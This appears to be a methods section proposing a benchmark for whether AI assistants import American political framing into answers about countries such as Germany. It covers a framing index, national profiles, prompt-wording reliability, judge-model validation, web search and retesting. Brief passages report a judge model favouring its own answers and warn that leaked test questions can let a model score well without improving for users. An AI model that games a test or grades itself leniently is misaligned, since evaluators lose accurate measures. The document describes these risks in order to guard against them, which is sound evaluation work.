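A positive value means the answer is closer to the American profile than to the local one. Suppose a model answers a question about German unemployment benefit, and the profiles have these shares.

| Frame | Answer (%) | Germany (%) | United States (%) |
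|---|---|---|---|
| Work incentives | 45 | 25 | 50 |
| Insurance rights | 20 | 50 | 15 |
| Need | 35 | 25 | 35 |

The differences from the German profile are 20, 30 and 10 points. Half their sum is 30 points, so the distance is 0.30. The differences from the American profile are 5, 5 and 0 points, which gives a distance of 0.05. The index is 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25, so the answer is much closer to the American debate.

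The index cannot exceed the distance between the two countries' own profiles, here 0.35. If Britain's profile were only 0.15 from the American one, no answer about Britain could score above 0.15, however American it was. Dividing the index by the distance between the countries makes results easier to compare. The German example would then score 0.25 / 0.35 = 0.71 on a scale from −1 to 1.

Testers should publish both distances as well as the index. An answer that discussed only need would be 0.75 from the German profile and 0.65 from the American one. Its index of 0.10 would suggest a slight American influence, though the answer resembles neither debate. Repeating the calculation with a British profile in place of the American one would show whether the influence is British instead.

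The next table shows how the index could separate language from country. The values are for questions about unemployment benefit and are measured against the German and American profiles.

| | German prompt | English prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Germany named | −0.10 | 0.05 |
| No country named | 0.00 | 0.25 |

When the prompt names Germany, switching from German to English raises the index by 0.15. Naming Germany in an English prompt lowers the index by 0.20, but the answer remains slightly closer to the American debate. The 0.25 may not be a fault, since an American might have asked the question, but the 0.05 is harder to excuse because the user had named the country.

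The index misses imported vocabulary, and it counts an argument about work incentives the same way whether it comes from a German employers' association or an American senator. Local reviewers should therefore check a sample of low-scoring answers for foreign terms and opposing sides that the profile does not record.

The list of frames could also bias the result. *Framing Migration* (2025), a study of British parliamentary debates, developed a list of frames and then had a language model choose only from that fixed list. A fixed list makes coding consistent, but one developed from American debates might have no category for insurance rights. German arguments about those rights would then be coded as "other" or under the nearest American heading. The list should draw on debates from all the countries being compared, and testers should revise it if one country's arguments often fit none of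 the frames.

### Where the local profiles come from

No single source represents a national debate. Parliamentary speeches have dates, speakers and parties attached, but they follow the government's agenda and exclude parties without seats. Manifestos set out what each party wants to emphasise, so they may contain little about an unpopular pension reform that every party expects to support. Newspapers include the views of unions, charities and employers but favour conflict and new events, and a few large titles can dominate a sample.

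The choice of source can change the result. Suppose the German profile above came from speeches, and a profile based on newspapers was 40 per cent work incentives, 30 per cent insurance rights and 30 per cent need. The distance between the same answer and the newspaper profile would be 0.10, and the answer's index would fall from 0.25 to 0.05. Testers should calculate the index separately for each source and report an import only if the sources agree.

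An average can also match no party's profile, as when one party talks almost entirely about insurance rights and another about work incentives. Comparing the answer with each party as well would show whether an answer that seems American is close to one German party's profile. Testers also have to decide whether to weight parties equally or by their votes, and whether to include people whom no party represents.

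The European Parliament speeches that Lerner and Yvon collected are useful for checking the graders because the collection contains the same 72,234 passages in 21 languages. Graders should assign a passage the same frame in Swedish as in English. If they often do not, the grading or the translation is at fault, and the same fault could explain a difference between an assistant's Swedish and English answers. The speeches would make a poor national profile because they date from 2009 to 2011 and the European Parliament does not set national pensions.

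### How many wordings are enough

Much of the difference between two answers may come from the wording of the prompt. In *Clash of Languages*, about 12 per cent of the variation in scores was systematic, and 88 per cent lay between prompts for the same model, language and topic. Averaging over *n* wordings divides the 88 by *n*, so the reliability of the average is

*R* = 12 / (12 + 88/*n*).

Reliability is the expected correlation between the original measurement and a repeat with *n* new wordings. This is equivalent to the Spearman-Brown formula, which psychologists use to work out how long a test should be.

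| Wordings | Reliability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.58 |
| 30 | 0.80 |
| 66 | 0.90 |

One wording reveals almost nothing about a model's usual answer, and ten are too few to support a claim about one model on one issue in one language, so the proposed test uses 30. Amayuelas and colleagues checked reliability directly by comparing scores from five prompts with scores from another five. For a single model, language and topic, the correlation was 0.398, close to the 0.41 that the formula predicts.

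They also report a reliability of 0.93 for ten prompts, which is higher than the 0.58 in the table because it applies to averages across all 11 models. Each average uses 110 passages instead of ten, so much more of the variation from wording cancels out, while the pattern that the models share remains. The higher figure supports statements about how models in general respond to a topic in Thai or Swedish, but not about how one assistant discusses pensions in Swedish.

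The 12 per cent figure comes from a measure of stance on topics other than welfare, so a pilot study should estimate the equivalent figure for frames. If frames depend less on wording than stance does, fewer prompts would be enough. Running the same prompt 30 times is not a substitute for varying the wording.

Unreliable scores also make a model look less responsive to national differences than it is. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) corrects for this by dividing the correlation between models' estimates and survey results by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Suppose the correlation between a model's emphasis on insurance rights and the emphasis in national debates is 0.50 across a large set of countries. If the reliabilities of the two measures are 0.58 and 0.90, the corrected correlation is 0.50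 / √(0.58 × 0.90) = 0.69. This estimates what the correlation would be with perfect measurement, but it does not make any single country's score more precise.

Rankings of models need similar caution. When Dalerci and colleagues gave 15 models three differently worded requests to summarise legal texts, some models moved by as many as seven places on the combined score. In their question-answering test, the top model was statistically indistinguishable from 15 others. Grouping models with similar scores would be more honest than ranking them individually.

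### Checking the judge models

People cannot grade 15,000 answers per model at a reasonable cost, so judge models would have to grade most of them. The choice of judge can change the result considerably. Amayuelas and colleagues had three models grade the same 2,419 pairs of answers for even-handedness. Gemini 3 Flash rated 85.9 per cent of the pairs even-handed, and GPT-5.4 mini 97.2 per cent. The researchers examined 12 of the disputed pairs themselves, and their verdict matched Gemini's on 11. GPT-5.4 mini had passed long answers that did not do what the user asked, such as ones that listed the requested arguments and then rebutted each one.

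The third judge, Cohere's Command A, rated its own answers as even-handed 12.9 percentage points more often than the other two judges did. The other two showed no clear bias towards their own answers, and Dalerci and colleagues found none in the three judges they compared. Since self-preference varies, no model should grade its own developer's answers. Peters and colleagues used three judges from developers whose models they were not testing and took the majority verdict.

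A majority vote helps less if all the judges have learned the same American idea of a balanced debate. The judges should therefore receive the local list of positions and definitions of the frames, with examples from that country. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) tests a related method, giving the judge a scored example before it grades a new answer. Like an anchoring vignette, the example gives the judge a fixed point on the scale.

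Agreement between repeated runs is not enough either, because a model can consistently apply the wrong standard. Dalerci and colleagues found that scores differed two to four times as much between judges as between repeated runs of one judge. They also had models write about eight values from the German constitution, including social justice, and used two methods to score how favourable the texts were. A judge model gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B one of the highest scores, 0.976 out of 1, while a smaller classifier trained on German parties' statements gave it one of the lowest, 0.621. Without human grades, nobody can tell which score was more accurate.

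Human coders should therefore grade perhaps 200 answers in each language, with at least two coders per answer. The coders should not know which model wrote an answer or what the judge decided. Some disagreement is unavoidable. The two English-speaking raters in *Clash of Languages* chose the same point on a five-point scale for 62 per cent of passages and were within one point of each other for about 90 per cent. Discussing disagreements helps to clarify the instructions, but testers should also report how often coders agreed beforehand.

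Testers can use the human grades to correct the judge's totals. In *WildSeek*, Ceron and colleagues compared their judge with human labels on 222 answers to real users' questions. The judge found 75 per cent of the real failures, and 87 per cent of the failures it reported were real. If such a judge reported failures in 10 per cent of answers, the true rate would be about 10 × 0.87 / 0.75 = 11.6 per cent. Testers would need to repeat this check in every language. If a judge missed a quarter of imported frames in English and half in Swedish, the assistant would look better in Swedish even if it imported frames equally often in both languages.

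### Web search and longer conversations

Many assistants search the web before they answer, so testers should run the test with search on and off. Search may not reduce US bias, since it made that bias more common in two of the three models that Ceron and colleagues tested with it. Testers should save the pages an assistant retrieves and record which country each one is about. They should also record the date and the user's apparent location, since both can change the results.

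To find out why search changes an answer, testers could supply the documents themselves, as Peters and colleagues did. They could ask the same question about German pensions with German articles, with American articles, and with both. If American arguments appear only when the assistant is given American articles, the search results are the problem. If they appear even with German articles alone, the model is more likely the cause.

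Real conversations also continue after the first answer. A scripted user could ask in English whether unemployment benefit is too generous and mention only in her second message that she lives in Germany. Graders would compare the second answer with one from a new conversation that named Germany at the start. The assistant might switch to German rules but continue the American argument it had begun. In a third message, the user could disagree with the answer, which would show whether the assistant abandons a position it had described fairly. *Polistemics* and *MÖVE* did not test such conversations.

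### Repeating the test

Developers update their models often, so a result may soon be out of date. Repeating a fixed set of prompts every few months would show whether an assistant has changed. Each round should also run some prompts several times, because a model may give different answers to the same prompt even at its least random setting. The judges in *Polistemics* were also unstable, and their repeated verdicts on whether an answer had softened a party's language disagreed for 18 per cent of items.

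Published questions can end up in training data, which lets a model improve on the test without improving for users. Dalerci and colleagues keep some of their material private for this reason. In the proposed test, half of the wordings could stay private, and a much higher score on the public wordings would suggest that the model had trained on them.

The answer keys and national profiles need updating as well. A German key from early 2025 would treat the citizen's allowance as the current benefit, and a profile from an election year may overstate the issues that dominated the campaign. When testers update a profile, they should rescore the previous round's answers with it. Otherwise an assistant's index could fall because the German debate had moved closer to the American one, even though the assistant's answers had not changed.
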